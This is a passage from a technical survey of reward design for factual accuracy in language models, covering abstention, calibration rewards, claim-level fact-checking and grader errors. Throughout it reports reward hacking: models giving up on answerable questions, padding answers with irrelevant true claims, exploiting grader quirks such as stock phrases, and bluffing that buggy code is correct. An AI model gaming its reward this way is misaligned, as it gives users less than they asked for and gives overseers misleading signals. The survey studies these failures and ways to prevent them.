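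Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, also account for how much evidence the group provides. They first treat every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then use the right and wrong attempts to calculate the probability Q that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%. The abstention reward is 0.5 × (2Q − 1). With five right and ten wrong attempts, Q is about 0.89 and the reward about 0.39. One right and two wrong attempts give the same accuracy but less evidence, so Q is only 0.69 and the reward 0.19. A second part of the method penalises answers whose probability, averaged over their tokens, does not match their correctness.

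Zhang and colleagues compared this with TruthRL's reward on three sets of factual questions. For Llama 3 8B, wrong answers fell from 20.3% to 14.2% of all questions on average, but correct answers fell by about as much, from 42.2% to 36.0%, so the model became more cautious without getting better at judging when to be cautious. Qwen2.5-7B did better, with wrong answers falling from 22.9% to 19.2% and correct ones rising from 38.3% to 40.0%.

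The method in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) is designed for models that search the web. Before this training begins, it estimates the chance of a correct answer using a version of the model that always answers. The reward for abstaining is higher when that chance is low, and a further adjustment for each batch discourages the model from abstaining too much or too little. Estimates made in advance can go out of date as the model learns. Wei and colleagues gave this as the reason their results got slightly worse when they added a fixed list of unknown questions to their three-valued reward.

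### Rewarding stated confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and states its confidence, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold. This requires a reward that gives the model an incentive to state the true probability that its answer is correct.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

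where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

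The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For our station, the best guess earns 0.09 on average when stated with 30% confidence and −0.4 when stated with certainty. A year with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.01 on average, so the model gains nothing by choosing a less likely answer, even if it states that answer's probability just as accurately.

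RLCR's reward also follows from the answer threshold. Suppose the model states its confidence before it learns the error penalty, and an examiner then draws a threshold t at random and sets the matching penalty, t/(1 − t). The model's answer counts if its stated confidence is above t, and otherwise it abstains. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that when the reward is averaged over thresholds, the model can never raise its expected reward by misstating its confidence or answering wrongly on purpose. If the examiner draws t with density 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, the average is exactly RLCR's reward. A single training run therefore prepares the model for every error penalty.

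Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two articles. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant articles. They trained other models on mathematics. Calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. "Other subjects" are five or six datasets outside the training subject.

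| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training (HotpotQA test) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

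Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without this analysis still had an error of 0.09, with less than half as much text per answer.

The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, the average probability of the answer's tokens did slightly better, at 72%, but was badly calibrated. A separate classifier trained to predict that model's errors came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07, but did worse in most comparisons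 on other subjects.

Damani and colleagues also found that, on unfamiliar subjects, the model could be highly confident in several incompatible answers to the same question. If it answered 1874 with 70% confidence in one attempt and 1871 with 60% confidence in another, at least one of those confidence levels would be too high.

### Confidence rewards that models exploit

RLCR works because the penalty for poor calibration is never large enough to outweigh the point for a correct answer. Other ways of scoring forecasts do not have this property. The logarithmic score adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. By itself it rewards accurate confidence, but the penalty has no limit. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Answering honestly earns on average

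0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19.

A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0 + ln 1 = 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that the model's best answer earns less than this on average whenever it has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Limiting the penalty is not enough if its weight is too high. If the squared term in RLCR's reward counts double, an honest answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%.

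Tan and colleagues tested whether models actually learn this trick, which they call "confidence reward hacking". They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards, including versions of HotpotQA in which they had removed some of the articles. These are the accuracies on that set, by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with squared penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
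| Correctness with double squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models learned to give up, especially on the questions they found hardest. Some wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That reply is at least honest, but they gave it to questions they could have answered, and with the last reward the model gave up on almost every question. There was a similar collapse on an advanced mathematics set with both the doubled penalty and the logarithmic score, but little damage on an easier mathematics set or the unaltered HotpotQA. So a developer who tested an exploitable reward only on questions the model usually gets right could miss the problem.

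Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score to about 0.19 kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. At this weight, giving up increases the model's expected reward only when its chance of being right is below 1 in 203. Tan and colleagues suggest removing even that incentive by preventing the model from stating confidences more extreme than 1 in 203.

A reward that Tan and colleagues prove safe from this kind of exploitation still cut accuracy on the easier problems of the advanced mathematics set from 53% to 33%. RLCR also gives a model little incentive to attempt very hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 points on average, barely more than the 0 for writing "Unknown" with zero confidence.

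### Choosing the threshold after training

Once a model states its confidence, a developer can apply the answer threshold without further training. With L = 3, the system would show answers with a stated confidence above 75% and replace the rest with "I don't know". The same model could serve a quiz app with a threshold of 50% and a pharmacy with one of 99%. In Che and colleagues' experiments, training on stated confidence improved accuracy and calibration and increased the share of questions answered.

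The threshold is only as reliable as the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model still had an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy on subjects outside its training, and it tended to be overconfident. With a gap like that, the pharmacy could show many answers whose chance of being correct is well below 99%. A developer would need to check calibration on the questions users actually ask, which again requires known answers.

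These rewards also treat every answer as either right or wrong. A biography with 36 true claims and 4 false ones does not have a single probability of being correct. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work.

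## Automated fact-checking as a reward for long answers

A grader can give a biography partial credit by checking its claims one at a time. Suppose a user asks about the architect of our station and the model writes: "Thomas Hale was born in Leeds in 1832. He designed the station, which opened in 1871. His brickwork is like a warm coat." An automatic checker would proceed as follows:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims: Hale was born in Leeds in 1832, Hale designed the station, the station opened in 1871, and Hale's brickwork is like a warm coat.
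2. It drops the claim about the coat, because no evidence could prove or disprove it.
3. A search program retrieves evidence for each remaining claim from Wikipedia or the web.
4. A language model decides whether the evidence supports each claim. Here the evidence supports the first two, but gives 1874 as the opening year.
5. The program combines the verdicts. Two of three claims have support, so the biography scores 67%.

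### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. It splits a text into "atomic" facts with one piece of information each, so Hale's birthplace and birth year count separately. The score is the average share of facts that Wikipedia supports, leaving out biographies the model declined to write. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, and the best automatic versions came within 2 percentage points of the human scores.

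SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses Google Search and covers subjects beyond those in FActScore. It also adds a step that rewrites vague claims such as "He designed the station" to name the person, and another that drops claims that seem irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that the relevance step also removed claims worth checking. Both FActScore and SAFE try to extract every claim, including claims that nobody can verify, which may then count against the model. SAFE also produced trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number".

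VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each about a single event or state, and uses the surrounding sentences to identify whom a pronoun such as "he" refers to. It keeps the details of an event in one claim. If an answer correctly says that Hale was born in Leeds but gives the wrong year instead of 1835, FActScore would count one supported fact out of two, while VeriScore would count none out of one. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. However, VeriScore doesn't check relevance, so a true claim about something else counts as much as one about Hale.

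A claim that VeriScore labels "unsupported" is not necessarily false, because the label covers both claims that search results contradict and claims for which they are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%.

### Precision and recall

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number with support. The usual measures are

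precision = S/T,

recall at K = min(S/K, 1),

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where K is the number of supported claims expected of a complete answer. F1@K is 0 if S is 0.

Precision does not measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen. F1@K penalises omissions, but it can favour long answers too strongly. With K = 20, an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 80%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 0.53. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. The second answer scores higher even though it contains 20 unsupported claims instead of 2.

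The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison, so a model's score depends on which models it is compared with. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that changing the set of models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) avoids K by measuring how much of a list of important facts an answer covers.

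### How simple rewards go wrong

If the reward is precision alone, "Thomas Hale was an architect" scores 100%, while a biography with 36 true claims and 4 false ones scores 90%. Stopping early is also safer because, as Min and colleagues found, claims later in a biography are less accurate. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 8B that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and rewarded it only for answers with no unsupported sentences. Within a few steps its answers became much shorter, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones.

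Counting supported claims has the opposite problem, because a model could score very well by answering every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case from early experiments. A model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

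### A reward with three parts

To prevent both problems, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues propose

reward = S/(1 + T) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·R.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, and the second rewards detail. R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

Suppose one answer about Hale stays on topic and makes some mistakes, while another says it knows little about Hale and gives a lecture on Victorian architecture. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, they score as follows:

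| | Biography of Hale | Lecture on architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims (S) | 7 | 29 |
| All claims (T) | 10 | 30 |
| S/(1 + T) | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 × log(1 + S) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 × R | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Reward | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The lecture gets the higher reward even though the judge prefers the biography. Without the detail term, μ would have to be about 0.3 to reverse the order. The first term already favours longer answers, since one true claim alone scores 0.5 and nine score 0.9.

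If λ = 0, adding a claim with a probability p of having support raises the expected reward when

p > S/(1 + T).

This threshold resembles the answer threshold for short questions, except that it changes with the rest of the answer. For the biography of Hale, it is 64%. A statement that architects draw plans is almost certain to pass the fact-check, so adding it raises the expected reward.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a fixed threshold instead. Each claim scores 1 − ε if it is correct and −ε if it is not, so adding a claim raises the expected reward when its probability of being correct, p, is greater than ε. Padding an answer with true claims would still raise the reward, but the whole answer gets −1 if its relevance, verifiability or faithfulness falls below a set minimum.

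### Results with the three-part reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers with written-out reasoning, using the most precise of ten attempts at each of 3,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more prompts. They cut VeriScore's time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, which made it practical as a reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

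| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| S/(1 + T) only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| With detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| With relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| With both (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| With both (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It had learned to add true but general statements that did not answer the question. A small relevance term largely prevented this, perhaps because competing answers to one prompt usually differ less from each other than the biography and the lecture above do. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with relevance and no detail term as their main model. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the original's, and it gave 23% more supported claims.

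Part of this gain came from fine-tuning, which alone raised precision to 55.9% but reduced the number of supported claims to 17.5. Training the fine-tuned model further on pairs of more and less precise answers raised precision to 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but the win rate was only 37.8%. Nobody checked the results by hand. The researchers used different language models as judges in training and in the final test, but they used VeriScore's method in both, so some of the improvement could consist of claims that suit that method.

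### An independent test of five methods

Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of this method in October 2026, together with four others. They call it FactGRPO. The other four were:

- **FLAME**, which fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual prompts and then trains it on pairs of answers ranked by precision.
- **FactAlign**, which labels an answer as good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, and also labels individual sentences.
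- **KnowRL**, which gives short answers 2 points if they are correct, 1 for abstaining and −1 if they are wrong, with further terms for format and for facts in the model's reasoning.
- **FAITH**, which estimates whether a model knows the answer to a short question, adds the estimate to the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly.

Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in its original setting, as far as the released code and data allowed. None reproduced in full. FLAME scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than standard training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. A judge preferred its answers to the standard version's only 37.7% of the time, compared with the original 51.2%, so the claim that FLAME doesn't reduce helpfulness did not hold. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it started from, but a version retrained without some of the original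 data scored 2.6 points lower. FAITH gained 0.33 points on average, compared with a published 1.20 for the same stages, and almost never abstained.

KnowRL's released model did reproduce its published gain on the short SimpleQA questions. Accuracy, which counts only the questions the model answers, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. However, the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500 questions. KnowRL's scoring favors abstention whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds, so a weak model can expect a higher score by declining almost everything.

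Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and scored all the results the same way. These are the results for 490 biographies. The last column counts only supported claims that another language model judged relevant.

| Method | Claims per answer | Supported | Precision | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
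| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

No method was significantly better than the original model overall. FAITH has the highest precision because its average biography is three words long. FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in the last column is statistically significant when K is 20, but not when K is 23. No method improved significantly on 248 general factual prompts or on SimpleQA either. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH about 25.

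### Padding in the reproduction

Supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. In the first training run, which left out the relevance term, Amatya and colleagues found cases much like the lecture on architecture. When they asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information and described what garden designers do. That answer earned 0.93 on the first term of the reward. After a second run with the full reward, answers with more irrelevant claims still had higher rewards on average.

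This shows that padding raises the reward, but not that training caused the padding. FactGRPO included such claims in 36% of biographies, the lowest share among the methods that produced long answers; the highest was about 46%. Its reward also barely rose during training. Better evidence that models learn to exploit the reward comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose model's win rate fell to 36.9% when they rewarded detail without relevance.

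The relevance filter may be too strict. Two of the researchers hand-checked a sample of its decisions. Among the claims on which they agreed, they judged 99% of those the filter kept to be relevant, but only 55% of those it removed to be irrelevant.

### How far the negative result goes

The study tested one 8-billion-parameter model and trained it once with each method. It trained only small adapters, which are weights added to the model, and left the original weights fixed. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had adjusted all the model's weights when they trained with FactGRPO. The study also gave FactGRPO only 400 steps of reinforcement learning, 11% of the original amount. KnowRL and FAITH were designed for short questions, so long biographies were a hard test for them. Amatya and colleagues also had to replace some missing data and models, and only one of the five original teams had answered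 their questions.

The shorter reinforcement learning cannot explain the whole difference for FactGRPO, because part of the difference appears before that stage begins. In the original paper, fine-tuning alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. When Amatya and colleagues fine-tuned on the same released examples, precision rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. The cause could be the adapters, or it could be the scoring, since the two teams' scores for the same model differed by 9 points before any fine-tuning.

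The choice of evidence also affects the comparison. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods with long answers, and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the original model to significantly above it. The negative result therefore leaves open whether FactGRPO's full training works, although it shows that the published gains are hard to reproduce.

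### One verdict for the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) score each answer as a whole during training rather than counting its claims. A language model compares the answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. A claim that the documents do not mention therefore does not lower the reward, whether it is true or false.

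Padding an answer never raises this reward, because every extra claim adds some risk of a contradiction. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting a document, an answer with 20 claims earns 0.36 on average, one with 10 earns 0.60, and an abstention earns 1. The penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps answers informative. With a weak penalty, the model learned to give very short answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

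For Qwen3 8B, the new reward cut the average share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while a reward based on VeriScore cut it to 40.6%. The biographies became much shorter, from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Deleting claims at random would have left only about 4.0 correct ones, so the model dropped claims selectively. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the new reward lowered the score only from 54.7 to 53.9, while the VeriScore reward lowered it to 42.2.

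That last comparison may favour the new reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues say they stopped training when any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model's result is 23% below the starting score, so they may not have applied the rule to both rewards.

### Rewarding the points an answer should cover

Wang and colleagues address omissions directly by writing a rubric for each question, which is a checklist of required and optional points. Two language models draft the points and a third merges them. Covering the required points earns up to 0.8, and optional points add up to 0.2 once the answer has covered all the required ones. Their combined reward is

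0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × R,

where G is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, C is the rubric score, and R is the relevance judgment. A lecture on Victorian architecture would score poorly on C, however true it was. An answer with one unsupported sentence loses the 0.5 but can still earn credit for its content.

They trained Qwen3 4B and the version of Llama 8B based on DeepSeek-R1. Each cell below gives the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, the rubric score, and the number of claims per answer. The third row uses the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues with G in place of precision.

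| Reward | Qwen3 4B | Llama 8B (DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21% / 0.46 / 16.0 | 21% / 0.36 / 19.4 |
| Support only | 41% / 0.33 / 11.7 | 51% / 0.16 / 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 31% / 0.42 / 19.9 | 50% / 0.22 / 8.9 |
| Rubric only | 10% / 0.55 / 36.0 | 15% / 0.53 / 34.5 |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27% / 0.50 / 24.9 | 38% / 0.46 / 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone made answers safer but less complete, and rewarding the rubric alone did the reverse. The combined reward improved both measures for both models. It also improved results on creative writing and a separate set of tasks with checklists, neither of which was part of the training.

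The improvement depended on the kind of question. When Qwen had a document to work from, the share of answers with no unsupported sentence rose from about 44% to 58%. When it had to write biographies from memory, the share fell from about 10% to zero. A checklist can teach a model to look for the relevant points in a document but cannot give it facts it never learned.

### What would decide between the results

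Amatya and colleagues tested only one of these three rewards, so their results do not contradict those for the whole-answer reward or the rubrics. For FactGRPO, the quickest way to investigate why the reproduction failed would be to score the fully trained model of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues on the shared benchmark. If the model kept most of its 23-point gain, the reduced training would be the likely reason, and if the gain disappeared, the scoring would be more likely.

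Comparing all three rewards would require fully training the same starting model several times with each. Researchers should report relevant supported claims, unsupported claims and abstentions separately, because a single score can hide a change in answer length. People should check a sample of the verdicts against evidence not used in the training reward.

Researchers should also compare each trained model's answers with the original model's answers, after removing the original model's least confident claims until both sets are equally long. A model that has only learned brevity would do no better than the shortened originals, while one that has learned which of its claims are reliable should include more correct claims at the same length.

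## When graders cannot tell whether an answer is true

Rewards for correct answers and for supported claims both depend on the grader's verdicts. Graders fail for several reasons:

- The grader may lack expertise. A general reader cannot tell whether a claim about control theory follows from the papers it cites.
- The evidence may be missing or expensive to obtain. The only record of a station's opening may be in a ledger that nobody has scanned. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, note that one claim in a long research report can take hours to check, and a report may contain hundreds.
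- The reference answer may be wrong or out of date. If the answer key says that our station opened in 1871, a model that gives the true year, 1874, loses the point.
- Experts may disagree, for instance because two historians trust different newspapers.
- The grader may be able to check only one of the possible verdicts. A failed test proves that a program has a bug, but no number of passed tests proves that it has none.

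### How grader errors move the answer threshold

With a perfect grader and an error penalty of L = 1, a model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Suppose the grader instead accepts a share f of wrong answers (the false-accept rate) and rejects a share g of correct ones. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the grader accepts it with probability

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f.

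Answering pays when this is greater than t = L/(1 + L), the threshold that the developer intended. Solving for p gives

p > (t − f)/(1 − f − g),

provided that f and g add up to less than 1. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, the thresholds are as follows.

| Wrong answers accepted | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 68.75% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

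With L = 1, the 30% guess about our station scores higher on average than "I don't know" once the grader accepts more than about 29% of wrong answers. At 50%, any guess with some chance of being right does. In general, this happens when the false-accept rate reaches the intended threshold. A larger penalty raises that threshold, so the grader can accept a larger share of wrong answers before guessing always scores higher.

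Rejecting correct answers has the opposite effect. If the grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the threshold for L = 1 rises to 62.5%, so the model should abstain on some questions it would probably get right.

A developer who knows the false-accept rate can compensate for it. If the rate is 20%, raising L from 1 to 1.5 restores the 50% threshold. But this works only if the grader is equally likely to accept every wrong answer.

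### How often graders are wrong

Model graders are good at comparing a short answer with a reference. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compares the grades that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two people gave to 400 short answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.95, and the model's agreement was 0.97 with one and 0.93 with the other. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two model graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.

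Graders can agree closely even when the reference answer is wrong or incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that graders who see only a reference give low scores to correct answers that it omits. Averaging several graders' scores cannot remove this error, because they all make it.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports enough detail to calculate both error rates for a model that graded answers about legislation. Humans judged 72.0% of the answers correct and 28.0% wrong. The grader rejected 15% of the correct answers, often because they were less specific than the official answer, and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. With L = 1, these errors would raise the threshold to about 57%.

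Other graders are too lenient. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts on mathematics answers from each of three older models. Gemma 2 27B had a false-accept rate of 15% and rejected no correct answers, while GPT-4o accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10% of the correct ones. All the errors involved units. On factual HotpotQA questions, Gemma had a false-accept rate of 4% and a false-reject rate of 1%.

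A grader also has to distinguish abstentions from incorrect answers. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of Korean factual questions, found that a grader using the original SimpleQA instructions too often labelled irrelevant or garbled answers "not attempted" instead of "incorrect". The grader agreed with human experts on this distinction 75% of the time, and 98% after the researchers rewrote the instructions. If only incorrect answers lose points, a model graded under the original instructions could avoid the penalty by giving an irrelevant or garbled answer.

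The accuracy of automatic labels for claims within longer texts depends on whether the label is "supported" or "unsupported". Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 of VeriScore's labels. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. A reward based on these labels would rarely favour an unsupported claim, but it would penalise many supported ones. In *Peerify* (2026), automatic labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims from peer reviews, and agreement was about as high for subjective claims as for objective ones.

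Human experts can do much worse than these figures suggest. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports on questions from their own fields. Some of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% right. Four in five of the test claims contained a planted error, so even if the specialists wrongly rejected every sound test claim, they must have accepted about a quarter of the false ones.

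The specialists did better when they judged evidence they had not gathered themselves. In each round, a model produced arguments against some of the existing labels, and the specialists decided which side had the stronger case. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds. The models also improved from round to round, so part of the gain may come from better evidence.

### Errors that training can exploit

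The false-accept rate can change during training. Suppose a grader accepts any answer with a footnote, and 10% of the model's wrong answers have one. The false-accept rate starts at 10%, but it can approach 100% as the model learns to add footnotes. If the grader instead accepted 10% of wrong answers at random, its errors would have no pattern for the model to learn.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that whether a grader's errors are random or systematic matters more than how often they occur. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. But random errors can also be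 harmful. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

The keyword experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a deliberately planted flaw, but models also learn to exploit unintended ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a model grader that tended to accept answers opening with stock phrases about reasoning. After another model was trained against this grader, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

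A better grader reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with a weak or a strong grader, then compared the grader's verdicts with those of a panel of reference models. With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. With the strong grader, the two rose together, but the panel still rejected 15–21% of the newly credited points in medicine and 19–28% in science.

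Developers cannot detect this kind of failure from the training record alone. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) write the share of correct answers as a(1 − q), where a is the share of answers the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward increases but the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 48%. A developer who sees only the grader's verdicts can observe a but not q.

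Moya and colleagues prove that if the grader accepts every correct answer, no analysis of the record can fill this gap. If the archive wrongly gives 1871 for our station, the record looks the same as it would if 1871 were right. Audits help where more logging does not, because an auditor determines whether some of the accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues used audits to correct the training updates of a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell, and this reversed the decline in correctness.

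### When the grader can check only one verdict

In *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026), Bottman and Oblomkov analysed a grader that can confirm that code is buggy but not that it is correct. They gave models short Python functions and asked whether each was correct. One function should have computed the nth term of a sequence as a + (n − 1) × d, but it used n − 2 instead of n − 1, so for a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2 it returned 7 instead of 9. A model that answers "buggy" and gives these inputs has supplied a counterexample that a program can confirm, but no test can confirm the answer "correct".

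Suppose the reward for "correct" is b, whether or not the function works, and the reward for "buggy" with a valid counterexample is r. On a buggy function, saying "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for a counterexample earns r only if the model finds a valid one. If it succeeds with probability p, its average reward is p·r, so training should favour the attempt when

p·r/b > 1.

One of the code models found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, so r must be at least 1.36 times b. The answer threshold is a special case of this rule. Adding L to every reward gives L for abstaining, 1 + L for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Setting b = L and r = 1 + L then gives p > L/(1 + L).

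Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on code, on abstention in grade-school mathematics, and on logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They used the puzzles as a substitute for code because a program can check every answer exactly. No run with p·r/b above 1 ended in bluffing, but some runs with p·r/b slightly below 1 didn't either.

To explain the exceptions, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a real checker, which rewarded only valid attempts, with a lottery, which rewarded attempts at random with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The two rewards therefore had the same average at the start. At p·r/b = 0.95, all four lottery runs on the easier puzzles collapsed into bluffing. All four checker runs bluffed more at first, then recovered, ending with the right verdict on 68–85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible.

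The checker runs recovered because the model got better at valid attempts. Its success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which lifted the ratio above 1. The lottery rewarded invalid attempts as much as valid ones, so it created no pressure to improve. In the "race" of the title, the success rate has to rise far enough before the model stops making attempts.

The simple rule leaves out the correct programs. Training on these programs, for which "correct" is the right answer, also makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct. At p·r/b = 1.25, both code models almost stopped reporting bugs and were still recovering when training ended.

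If the reward for finding bugs is very high, models make the opposite mistake and call correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would start above a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. Developers therefore have to keep the reward for bugs above the threshold but below an upper limit.

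Bottman and Oblomkov also propose a schedule called "generous, then cut". The developer first trains with a ratio well above 1 and a real checker, so that the model's success rate rises, then lowers the ratio only as far as the improved success rate allows. On the harder puzzles, three runs on this schedule ended with correct verdicts on 78–82% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible, compared with 20–47% for three runs that used the lower reward from the start.

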